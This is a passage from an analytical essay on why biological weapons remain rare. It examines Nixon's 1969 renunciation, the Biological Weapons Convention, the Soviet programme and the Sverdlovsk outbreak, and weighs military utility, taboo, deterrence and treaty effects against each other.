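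The exemptions are among the best evidence for the pessimistic reading. In a single decision, the administration gave up weapons it was not using but kept tear gas and herbicides, which it was using in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs wanted to use tear gas more extensively because they saw military value in it, according to the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Officials knew that many countries thought unrestricted use of tear gas in war violated the Geneva Protocol. They planned to ratify the Protocol anyway, with a statement that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

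Redundancy alone cannot explain what Nixon gave up, because by Kissinger's reasoning chemical weapons such as nerve gas were largely redundant too. Kissinger said it was inconceivable that the United States would rely on them if attacked in Western Europe, yet the administration kept a stockpile of about 30,000 tons. Chemical weapons worked fast enough for a battle, the Soviet Union was known to have them, and the Joint Chiefs said they would fight to keep them. Biological weapons were easier to give up partly because they had weak institutional support and it was unclear whether the Soviet Union had them.

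The decision was easier because it was reversible at first. The memorandum allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. According to Kissinger's talking points, the United States could quickly produce agents for offensive use with a research base and the existing factory in readiness. Spiers thought that starting from scratch would take two to three years.

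This fallback soon shrank. By July 1970 Laird planned to halve the research budget to $10 million, destroy the stocks and transfer the Army's biological laboratories and the Arkansas factory to the health department. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) nevertheless broke the president's orders by keeping a collection of agents and toxins, though it was tiny compared with the Army's programme. A Senate committee exposed the collection in 1975.

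Toxins needed a separate decision because the November memorandum did not mention them. Chemists can synthesise some toxins instead of getting them from living organisms. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making toxins either way. Laird wanted to allow only synthetic toxins, although the United States could not yet make any that way. The State Department wanted to give up toxins altogether, and in February 1970 Nixon agreed.

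Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one part of his paper on toxins had mattered to Nixon, a section on the president's authority and credibility. In it, Meselson quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how the president could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) On this account, Nixon's public promise of November 1969 made it hard for him to keep toxins. But giving them up was also a small concession. The Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins, an incapacitant, was worth further research, and Meselson remembers Kissinger adding that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

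### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

Meselson's main argument against biological weapons would hold even if they were useful. In 1963, as a consultant to the American arms control agency, he visited the Army's laboratory and asked why it was producing anthrax. An officer told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons for strategic use, which means attacking a country's population or economy instead of its army. Meselson concluded that the United States should worry about the low price.

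The argument is that nuclear weapons protect the position of the countries that have them because few others can afford them. A cheap weapon that could kill on a similar scale would let weaker states threaten the United States. If the United States developed such weapons and proved that they work, it would encourage others to get them. It already had nuclear weapons, so it would gain little from the new ones and would be better off if nobody had them.

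This can be written as a simple comparison. Let B be the benefit to the United States of having its own biological weapons, given its other weapons. Let p be the amount by which its programme raises the probability that an enemy acquires them, and L the loss if that happens. Giving them up is in the country's interest when

p × L > B.

Suppose the harm from the weapons in enemy hands (L) is 100 times their benefit at home (B). An American programme that raises the probability of that harm by more than one percentage point then does more expected harm than good, even though B is above zero. The more harm the weapons can do, the stronger the case for giving them up, as long as the harm in enemy hands exceeds the benefit at home.

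The argument depends most on p. Meselson thought the main obstacle to a biological weapons programme was deciding to have one, since a basic weapon does not take great sophistication or money. If he was right, an American example could matter a good deal. But the staff summary said that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents. A government that already wanted the weapons might learn little from the United States, in which case American restraint would do little to stop it.

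It is uncertain how much this argument influenced Nixon. Meselson called it unbeatable, but he was speaking in his nineties and mistakenly attributed a 1969 debate about missile defences to a proposal by Reagan. The staff summary lists low cost among the weapons' characteristics but doesn't draw Meselson's conclusion from it. Kissinger came closer to that conclusion in the October meeting when he asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

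The argument is also hard to reconcile with the official case, because if biological weapons had no value to anyone, there would be no reason to fear a poor country acquiring them. The two are consistent only if the weapons' usefulness depends on who has them. A superpower gains little from a second means of mass killing, while a state with no nuclear weapons might gain a great deal. That makes American restraint self-interested, but it also means the states Meselson worried about did not have the same reason to hold back.

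### From renunciation to treaty

Diplomats had usually treated chemical and biological weapons together, as the Geneva Protocol did. In July 1969 Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. The proposal was attractive because governments might accept a ban on weapons that few armies relied on before settling the harder question of chemical weapons. Critics feared that a separate treaty would remove the pressure for a chemical ban.

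Spiers told the October meeting that the proposal was not widely supported, mainly because it separated the two kinds of weapons. The Soviet Union had its own proposal at the UN to ban both, and its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed it with the American secretary of state that autumn, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon's decision put the United States behind the principles of the British draft, but the Soviet government held out for more than a year.

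In March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and, with its allies, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The two superpowers presented identical drafts that August, and the BWC opened for signature the following April. As a concession to those who had wanted a joint ban, the treaty commits its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. It is not clear why the Soviet government changed its mind. It wanted better relations with the United States, but it may also have seen that a treaty without inspections would require it to give up very little.

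There were no inspections partly because effective ones would have had to be intrusive. Vannoy said in October 1969 that the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether another country could produce the weapons without inspecting sites on its territory, and the CIA's representative agreed. Kissinger added that it would take an obtrusive inspection even to tell whether a plant was for biological weapons. When he asked whether the United States would mind such inspections at home, Spiers said there would be complications. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its soil.

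William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would be a less acute problem if the United States limited itself to research anyway. Once the country had given up the weapons unilaterally, a treaty would require it to give up almost nothing more. The United States would gain if the Soviet Union complied, and a Soviet Union that cheated would have the same weapons it could have had without a treaty.

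This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that Soviet cheating would have done little harm. The staff summary accepted that a clandestine attack could kill large segments of the American population, and that the government could do little about it beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Giving up its own biological weapons left the United States little worse off against such an attack, because those weapons would not have stopped it and nuclear weapons were available for retaliation.

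Spiers had also said that the British draft ruled out offensive research, even for defensive purposes. The final treaty does not list research among the activities it forbids. That removed another possible drawback for governments that wanted to study how an enemy might attack them, but it left unclear where defence ended and preparation for war began.

### The Soviet judgement

The 1969 staff summary stated that no nation was known to consider biological warfare a vital or even an important part of its national security. The CIA's Edward Proctor was more careful and told the October meeting that information on Soviet plans was ambiguous at best. Within a few years, Soviet leaders were expanding their programme in breach of the new treaty.

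Soviet leaders decided to invest heavily in biological weapons, even though they also had thousands of nuclear weapons and could have concluded, as the Americans did, that biological weapons were redundant. They could have accepted Meselson's argument too, since a cheap strategic weapon would also help weaker states threaten Moscow.

Advisers influenced that decision too. Former Soviet scientists have credited the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov with persuading the leadership that new methods in molecular biology had military promise. Unlike the American scientists who used their standing to argue that biological weapons were unreliable and unnecessary, Ovchinnikov argued that better ones were possible. He also had an institutional motive, because military money could help Soviet biology catch up with the West.

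Fear of the United States may have contributed. Wampler suggests that American statements from the 1960s, the offensive questions left open in defensive research and the CIA's secret stocks led Soviet officials to suspect that the American programme had never ended. But the CIA's stocks became public only in 1975, so their exposure cannot explain a decision taken earlier in the decade. Whatever the motive, heavy Soviet spending doesn't prove that the weapons were useful, because the leaders may have misjudged them. Their decision does show that a nuclear power could see giving up these weapons as a significant loss.

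### A discovery or a judgement

American officials were right that diseases take time to develop and that contagious ones can spread beyond their target. These properties made biological weapons a poor choice for most battles. But the conclusion that the weapons had little military utility also depended on a view of what they were for. They were potentially very effective for killing civilians, and they added little only for a country that already had nuclear weapons and expected to keep them.

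Scientists outside the government helped form that view. On 25 July 1969, Meselson and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty chaired a meeting of 29 people in Massachusetts on chemical and biological weapons. Slater (1969), president of the Salk Institute, reported its conclusions to Kissinger in a letter a month later. The group thought biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might be reasonable. One participant proposed that the United States give up biological weapons unilaterally while keeping the right to answer a biological attack by any other means.

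Nixon's decision four months later was close to that position. The list of participants also includes Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff, who sat in on the October review meeting and wrote to Kissinger about the issue. This does not prove that the scientists supplied the government's reasoning, since the president's own scientific advisers and the Pentagon's civilians could have reached the same view by themselves. But the group that judged the weapons useless overlapped with the group that campaigned against them.

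The way officials ran the review also mattered. According to Kissinger's talking points for the October meeting, there already seemed to be general agreement on defensive research only, though the Joint Chiefs might dissent. At the meeting, Vannoy said the Joint Chiefs had circulated changes to give the options paper a better balance of pros and cons, and a State Department official replied that some of the changes would cause trouble for his department. On the evening of the announcement, Meselson asked Kissinger whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had, and that by working quietly they had made it hard for anyone to mobilise objections.

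The pessimists are right that the United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons in 1969, mainly because nuclear weapons could do the same job, and because keeping the biological weapons would have given it little protection against a state that cheated. They are wrong if they mean that the weapons could do little harm or that every capable state saw them as worthless. With different advisers, or a president who gave more weight to the Joint Chiefs' warning about nuclear cuts, the United States could have treated the same test results as a reason to keep the programme.

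## Whether the treaty and the taboo made the difference

Nixon's 1969 decision explains only why the United States gave up biological weapons, and he made it before the treaty existed. The optimistic reading depends on a broader claim, that the treaty and the taboo helped keep these weapons rare and unused. If they didn't help, the record shows only that states can do without a weapon they have little use for.

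### Four explanations and what each predicts

Cross and Carus think low military utility is the main reason so few states have wanted biological weapons. If they are right, the law should make little difference. States would mostly not seek the weapons even when owning them was legal, and would break the ban in the few situations where the weapons are useful.

The main rival explanation is the taboo. Michelle Bentley's article *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023), based on her book of the same name, argues that people find these weapons too disgusting and immoral to use. If so, we would expect governments to hold back even when they would gain from an attack, and to show similar restraint with other weapons that cause the same revulsion.

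Nuclear weapons could have produced restraint in two ways. They may have replaced biological weapons in the arsenals of countries that had both. If so, governments should lose interest in biological weapons once they have nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons may also have deterred attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks, according to the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024). If deterrence explains the restraint, attackers should choose victims with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector.

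Finally, the treaty itself may have changed behaviour, because governments keep formal promises or fear the consequences of breaking them. The number of programmes should then have fallen after 1975, and members should have behaved better than non-members. The treaty and the taboo are hard to separate, though. Cross and Klotz (2020), in *Twenty-first century perspectives on the Biological Weapon Convention*, credit the treaty with strengthening the near-universal norm against using the weapons, even though it has no means of enforcement. (A norm is a shared standard of behaviour, whether or not revulsion backs it.)

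### The record on either side of 1975

Before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in March 1975, no global treaty banned states from owning biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol banned their use, but it did not bind Japan until 1970 or the United States until 1975. Yet no state is known to have made a large biological attack in the thirty years from 1945 to 1975, or in the fifty-one years since. The BWC cannot have caused the first thirty years of non-use, and because the later years had the same result, they are no evidence that the treaty prevented any attacks.

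The thirty years without a large campaign before the treaty are only weak evidence for causes already present in 1945, such as the weapons' low utility, nuclear weapons or an older revulsion. At the 1900–1945 rate of large campaigns, the chance of seeing none is 51% in thirty years and 32% in fifty-one. The quiet period before the treaty was therefore about as likely as not, even if nothing new was holding anyone back. Large attacks were already so rare that no treaty could have visibly reduced them.

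Programmes are a better test, because there were more of them and the treaty targeted them. Their number peaked after the treaty took effect, the opposite of what the treaty explanation predicts, and the states under most suspicion today are all members. A defender of the treaty can answer that it worked slowly, since the number fell later, or that it stopped new programmes from starting.

That second answer is hard to check. Paxton (2024), in the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a further result from Carus's earlier survey. Besides the 23 countries in his count, 21 others had come under suspicion. Eighteen of those probably never had a programme, and only three considered one and went no further. Any evidence that the treaty dissuaded governments would be in that last group, but a government that considers a secret weapon and drops the idea leaves very little for historians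 to find.

### Why programmes ended

The way bioweapons programmes ended suggests that the treaty contributed little. According to Cross and Carus, the United States and all other Western countries had closed their programmes by the end of the 1960s. Britain, France and the United States had chosen to rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence instead. The Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes had ended by the 1990s, which Cross and Carus attribute largely to changes of regime.

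That is a fair description of Rhodesia and South Africa, where white-minority governments lost power. It fits Iraq badly, because Saddam Hussein ruled until 2003. His programme ended after he lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept UN inspections far more intrusive than anything in the BWC. This supports the use of coercion and inspections, but not reliance on a treaty without them.

Nuclear replacement explains the three Western cases well, and it has some statistical support. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a study by Horowitz and Narang which found that states seeking weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent became much less interested in chemical and biological weapons once they had the bomb. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme when it already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and South Africa had nuclear weapons in the 1980s while it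 ran a biological programme. The two countries that the United States now accuses of having offensive programmes, Russia and North Korea, both have nuclear weapons.

The purposes of the programmes help explain these exceptions. A government that wants to poison an exile without being blamed cannot use a nuclear weapon instead. Nuclear weapons could replace biological weapons only for states that wanted them for mass killing or deterrence, and even among those states the Soviet Union is an exception.

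Deterrence may help to explain why there have been no large attacks, but not why there are so few programmes. Japan used biological weapons against China, which could not reply in kind, and the probable small-scale users after 1945 included Rhodesia and South Africa, whose targets were guerrillas. This fits the idea that attackers avoid victims who can hit back hard. But a victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked, and the threat of retaliation has much less effect on a state that keeps its weapons in storage.

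### Why violators hide

Even Cross and Carus see the secrecy of these programmes as a sign that the norm has some force, and they think the motive for secrecy grew stronger after governments negotiated the BWC.

Secrecy also has an ordinary military purpose, because an enemy who knows about a weapon can prepare for it. But a weapon meant to deter has to be public. Most nuclear powers hid their programmes while building the bomb and then announced that they had it. No government has done this with biological weapons since the treaty took effect. Cross and Carus explain that to deter anyone, a state would have to announce that it had the weapons and would use them, which is untenable when nearly every country has joined the BWC and accepts the norm.

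This explanation weakens their argument. They count the failure of biological weapons to deter as one sign that the weapons have little use, but by their own account the norm partly caused that failure. A state might well be able to frighten its neighbours with a biological arsenal if owning one were as acceptable as owning missiles.

Secrecy also makes the weapons worse. In her chapter of Paxton's collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes at George Mason University, explains that biological agents are fragile and unpredictable, so scientists need years of hands-on experience and free discussion with colleagues to work with them. A secret programme has to split up the work and keep people apart, which she thinks is one reason that past programmes took a long time, cost a lot and seldom produced working weapons. By forcing programmes into secrecy,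 the ban may have reduced the military value of what they produced.

The different causes can be combined in a simple comparison. Let V be what the weapons would be worth to a government that could own them openly, and let h be the share of that value it loses by hiding them. Let K be the cost of building them, q the probability of exposure and P the political price of exposure. A secret programme is worthwhile only if

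(1 − h) × V > K + q × P.

Low military utility means V is small, and nuclear weapons make V smaller for the countries that have them. Technical difficulty raises K. The treaty and the taboo raise h and P, while inspections would raise q.

Suppose biological weapons are worth 10 to a government and a programme to build them costs 5. The government would build them if it could own them openly without political penalty. If it has to hide them, secrecy reduces their value by 40%, to 6, and the expected penalty for being caught adds 2 to the cost, bringing it to 7, so the government would not build them. If the weapons were worth 100 instead, the hidden programme would be worth 60 and still cost 7, so the government would go ahead. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a norm of moderate strength can decide the matter when a weapon is worth little and hardly affect it when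 a weapon is worth a great deal. Low utility and the norm could therefore both have been necessary for restraint in the same case.

### Bentley's case and the reply

Bentley would object that this comparison treats the norm as one more disadvantage to weigh. In her view, a government that really felt the taboo would not consider the weapons at all.

Bentley's chapter in Paxton's collection describes three features of the taboo. People feel disgust at disease as a weapon because it is invisible, invades the body and can spread from one victim to the next. They stigmatise it, rejecting it as abnormal. They also "fetishise" it, Bentley's term for treating it as an exceptional threat that deserves special attention. She admits that the facts don't always support the feeling. She notes in the 2023 article that an attacker can aim an agent that is not contagious, while a landmine kills whoever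 steps on it.

Other writers also think the revulsion is old and widespread. Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, calls it innate and considers it one reason armies have rarely used biological weapons. Ilchmann and Revill (2014), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons in the ‘New Wars’*, describe a long-standing, cross-cultural taboo on both poison and disease. *Poison weapons taboo* argues that both biology and culture shaped it. If the revulsion is ancient, however, it cannot on its own explain why the number of programmes rose for much of the twentieth century and then fell.

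Bentley's main argument in Paxton's collection works by elimination. Some analysts believe that biological weapons are potent, accessible and militarily useful. If they are right, or if the question is even open, a lack of utility cannot explain why states have not used the weapons, so there must be another reason, which she identifies as the taboo. This moves too fast, because nuclear deterrence and the difficulty of making the weapons work are also candidates. (She does mention fear of retaliation in kind in the article, but only as an explanation that overlooks the taboo.)

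*The Biological Weapons Taboo* draws on extensive archives to argue that the taboo was decisive in American policy on the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. The BWC calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", and James Leonard, an American ambassador involved in the treaty, later said that the United States wanted to "get a norm" against them "on the books". Leonard's remark is good evidence that American officials thought a norm would be useful, but much weaker evidence that a norm was restraining them, since their government had already given up the weapons. The officials who reviewed the programme in 1969 compared the advantages of keeping and using it at some length, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo that puts the subject beyond discussion. American archives also cannot show why Brazil or Sweden went without biological weapons.

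Bentley's third piece of evidence is what happened after the Soviet programme came to light. Other states did not abandon the taboo, the United States did not restart its own programme, and condemnation of the weapons grew. This shows that the norm can survive a serious violation. But the United States would have behaved the same way if it considered biological weapons redundant.

Bentley concedes that the taboo is "not a perfect restraint" and that some people see biological warfare as a realistic option. She also accepts that the world still needs what she calls strategic restraint, meaning measures that make an attack impractical or unprofitable. But she objects that policymakers praise the norm in public while treating it as a by-product of those measures. As a thought experiment, she suggests that a strong enough taboo would make all other controls unnecessary. This is true by definition,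 because nobody breaks a complete taboo, but it does not show that such a taboo exists or that anyone could create one.

Cross and Carus reject her explanation, citing a 2024 article in which Cross replied to it directly. They argue first that states readily outlaw weapons that seem useless, especially when signing brings diplomatic credit, so the norm largely results from the weapons' low utility. The American case supports this, since the government decided it could do without the weapons before it backed the treaty.

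Bentley's critics also argue that if the weapons had military or strategic utility, states would have used them in war. But a taboo would also keep states from using them, so the critics are assuming what they need to prove. By the same reasoning, nuclear weapons would have no utility either, because no state has used them in war since 1945. Bentley makes the opposite mistake when she treats non-use as a sign of the taboo, because the absence of attacks cannot settle which explanation is right.

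Cross and Carus add that the norm has arguably been challenged more in recent years without any rise in the number of programmes, so it cannot be the main thing keeping the number down. This is a good test in principle, but it depends on the norm having weakened, and Bentley thinks it has become stronger since the COVID-19 pandemic gave people an idea of what a biological attack might look like. She points to the emphasis on norms in the American biodefence strategy of 2022 and the British one of 2023. The count of programmes is also too uncertain for the test, as the shifts in the American findings since 2005 show.

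Covert killings are ambiguous evidence. Some states used biological weapons despite the norm where secrecy made them useful, which seems to support Cross and Carus, but a state that feared exposure would also choose small, deniable attacks. The choice of weapon is ambiguous too. In all the assassinations that Cross and Carus know of, the killers used toxins. The only known case in which anyone considered an infectious agent is a Soviet plan to kill the Yugoslav leader Tito. Killers may prefer toxins because toxins are more predictable or because they find spreading disease more repellent.

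The disagreement over norms is narrower than it sounds. Cross and Carus deny that norms explain the lack of use of biological weapons or the fall in the number of programmes. But at the start of their paper, they name limited utility and an "unusual degree of opprobrium" as the two main reasons biological weapons are rare. They later say that norms play an important role in supporting disarmament, and they list the political consequences of violating them among the things a government must weigh.

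### A survey experiment on revulsion

Allison and colleagues tested whether people object to a type of weapon as such or only to the damage it does. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a conflict in which Japan faced China and Russia in the East China Sea, then considered American strikes on an enemy munitions factory.

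The researchers used a conjoint design, in which people compare options whose features vary at random. Each strike used one of six types of weapon, had a 65% or 95% chance of success, and was described as killing "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. The target was Chinese or Russian. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of the weapon separately from the effects of the stated deaths and chance of success.

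Approval was lower than for a conventional strike by 0.24 points for cluster munitions, 0.73 for chemical weapons, 0.76 for biological weapons and 0.91 for nuclear weapons. The gap of 0.03 between chemical and biological weapons is no larger than the margin of uncertainty on either figure, so participants objected to the two about equally. Allison and colleagues also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. It exceeded 0.5, at least a medium effect, when conventional weapons were compared with each of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

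Raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount", the largest increase, lowered approval of a strike by 0.57 points on average. Switching from conventional to biological weapons lowered approval more. The researchers nevertheless call casualties the strongest influence on support, which matches what participants reported, since 71% called the number of casualties very important and 58% said the same of the weapon.

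Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% also increased support for a biological strike by only about 0.09 points, compared with 0.27 for a conventional one. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use*, the researchers' own account for general readers, reports that people chose a non-nuclear strike over a highly effective nuclear one 76% of the time, even when the non-nuclear strike was seven times as likely to fail. Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the pattern. About 87% of participants expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and almost the same share expected one after a chemical strike, though the researchers did not ask how severe it would be.

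Some of this aversion may not be a taboo. The penalty for using a biological weapon was 0.90 points when the strike would kill "some" people but only 0.57 when it would kill "a massive amount". Before choosing, participants had read short summaries of each weapon, which the researchers intended as reminders of its typical features. They may have doubted that a biological attack would kill only a few people, in which case part of the penalty was a judgement about casualties. Approval also had less room to fall for the deadliest strikes, because it was already near the bottom of the scale.

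The experiment is good evidence that many Americans dislike biological weapons for reasons beyond the harm they are told to expect. It is much weaker evidence about governments. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing polling data changed senior politicians' views, and in which public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force. But voters can punish only what they know about, and most biological weapons programmes have been secret. Participants also judged the use of a weapon in an open war, whereas the BWC bans having one at all. More than two-thirds of them strongly supported a ban on biological weapons, but this doesn't show what a defence ministry would do in private.

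The date also limits the result. By 2023 the BWC had been in force for almost 48 years, and Americans had just lived through a pandemic. Their revulsion may predate the treaty, or the treaty may have helped create it. Allison and colleagues expect similar attitudes elsewhere because earlier surveys on weapons found them in Britain, France, Israel, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. None of those countries is among the four that the United States has accused or suspects.

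### How other weapons compare

Other weapons bans can help test whether revulsion or inspections are enough to stop a weapon's use. Most of the relevant treaties are younger than the BWC, and their membership varies. Allison and colleagues note that the bans on chemical and biological weapons are nearly universal, while the United States has not joined the landmine ban or any treaty that explicitly bans nuclear weapons.

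| Weapon | Military utility | Inspections | Violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Low in battle, potentially high against civilians | None under the BWC | Soviet programme and several smaller ones | No known large attack since 1945 |
| Chemical | Moderate, mainly against people without protection | Permanent inspectorate since 1997 | Syrian attacks after Syria joined in 2013 | All declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023, but repeated use |
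| Nuclear | Very high as a deterrent | Regular in states that have promised not to build the bomb | Secret work in Iraq and Libya; North Korea built the bomb after announcing its withdrawal | Nine states have them; none used in war since 1945 |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Moderate, as a cheap way to defend ground | No standing inspectorate | Some use by members | Heavy use by non-members; five European members gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 |
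| Blinding lasers | Low, since armies have other ways to disable soldiers | None | None confirmed | No known use as a weapon of war |

Chemical weapons are the most useful comparison with biological weapons because the Geneva Protocol covers both and Americans object to them about equally. The chemical ban also has inspectors, unlike the biological one. Yet states have used chemical weapons far more often, which we would not expect if revulsion or inspections were decisive. Iraq attacked Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians with them in the 1980s, and Syria used them in its civil war before and after it joined the chemical ban. Chemical weapons work within minutes or hours, and commanders can see the result, so the difference in use is the best evidence that military utility matters more than the taboo.

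The comparison has weaknesses. Bentley warns against assuming that the two taboos are the same, since the weapons are so different. Armies also had far more experience with gas, which they used on a huge scale in the First World War. Chemical weapons may therefore be more common because they are easier to make and handle. When Iraq carried out its attacks, international law banned using chemical weapons but not possessing them.

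Iraq's later behaviour also points to deterrence. By the 1991 Gulf War it had biological as well as chemical weapons, yet it used neither against the American-led coalition, which included three nuclear powers. It had used gas freely against Iran, which had no comparable means of retaliation. Low utility would not explain why Iraq held back weapons it had found useful a few years earlier.

Of the weapons in the survey, nuclear weapons provoke the most revulsion and are the most valuable to their owners. States have not used them in war since 1945 but have not given them up, so a nuclear taboo, if there is one, has restrained use and had little effect on possession. Landmines show how a ban can weaken when circumstances change. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined the landmine treaty in peacetime, but left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they decided they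 might need mines to defend their borders. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, as far as anyone knows, but few armies wanted the weapon.

Inspections may still be useful despite the Syrian attacks. In Paxton's collection, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even imperfect inspections would disrupt a biological weapons programme. A government that expects inspectors may stop work, move it or destroy material. Moving biological agents can ruin them because they are fragile, and scientists may lose knowledge during the interruption. The BWC's record cannot show how well inspections would work, because the parties have never tried them.

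### What five weapons can establish

Five weapons are too few to separate four or more causes, especially when the same governments made most of the decisions. Suppose each weapon's outcome is either success or failure, and some feature of the weapon is present or absent at random. The chance that the feature matches all five outcomes is 1 in 32. With four unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 12%. The actual risk of a misleading match is higher, because analysts decide how useful a weapon is after they know whether states gave it up.

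A few cases can still rule out simple claims. The Soviet programme shows that joining a treaty does not guarantee that a state will comply, and Syria shows that this is true even of a treaty with inspectors. Chemical weapons show that revulsion is not enough to prevent use. Blinding lasers suggest that a ban can hold without inspections if the weapon has little value. But nearly every biological programme since 1975 has been secret, which is hard to explain if governments thought the norm had no force.

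Low utility is the best-supported single explanation for the rarity of biological weapons. Nuclear weapons were also an important part of the reason in Western countries, and deterrence is a plausible reason for the lack of large attacks. The optimists are probably right that the treaty and the taboo helped, but the effect looks modest. Both discouraged governments from owning the weapons openly, which made programmes harder to run and less useful for deterrence. This may have been enough to put off governments that saw only a small advantage in having the weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which expected a large advantage.

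## What happened to states that broke the ban

Pessimists say states could break the BWC without serious consequences. If so, the treaty did little to deter any government that thought the weapons were worth having. Their main example is the Soviet Union. Other states broke the ban too, and some suffered a great deal, though not always because they broke it.

### The Soviet programme under the treaty

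The Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme before it signed the BWC in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), which summarises the history Leitenberg published with Raymond Zilinskas in 2012, dates the decision to the end of 1971. The Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of work that had begun in 1928. In 1973 the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons.

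Besides Biopreparat, the programme included the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start production if a major war seemed near, and could have made thousands of tons of agent within a year. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. Its delivery systems for biological weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

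*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet officials classified the programme even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States still had an offensive programme and that the Soviet Union therefore needed one. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the claim about the United States was false, but they may not have told the people making decisions.

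Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the American bioweapons programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and concluded that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Soviet intelligence never found the imaginary programme, but under a treaty without inspections, Soviet leaders could not easily have confirmed that it did not exist.

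### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city 1,400 km east of Moscow. Rumours of an accident reached a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany that October. American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military biological facility in the city. In March 1980 the American embassy asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. They refused to discuss the details, arguing that the outbreak was an internal public health problem and that the treaty's duty to consult did not apply.

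The accusation was hard to prove. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine its evidence. Meselson doubted the evidence, partly because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that anthrax could have leaked from defensive research, which the treaty allows.

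The United States had also weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. When Soviet physicians came to the United States in 1988 to present the meat explanation, Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

Meselson later helped prove himself wrong. After the Soviet Union collapsed, his team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relies on a government list of 68 dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. The team mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the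 southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

The researchers dated the release to Monday 2 April. Five victims lived and worked outside the area but had attended army reserve classes inside it, which began that day. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, and it rarely did so during the rest of April. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern, so Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility.

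That established where the anthrax came from, but not whether the facility was violating the treaty. Meselson estimated that the release was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have been far larger. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States, supported them, saying the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The Russian defence ministry never accepted any of this. In 1998 one of its generals said his own analysis favoured sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

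The accident brought the Soviet Union years of bad publicity but no serious penalty. The government moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which by one estimate could have made 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. Soviet officials had good reason to conclude that they could survive being caught as long as the evidence was ambiguous and no foreigner could inspect the site.

### Private pressure on Gorbachev

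In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. David Kelly, a British government scientist who went on all the later visits to suspected sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that American and British intelligence had been collecting worrying information for years, but only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers.

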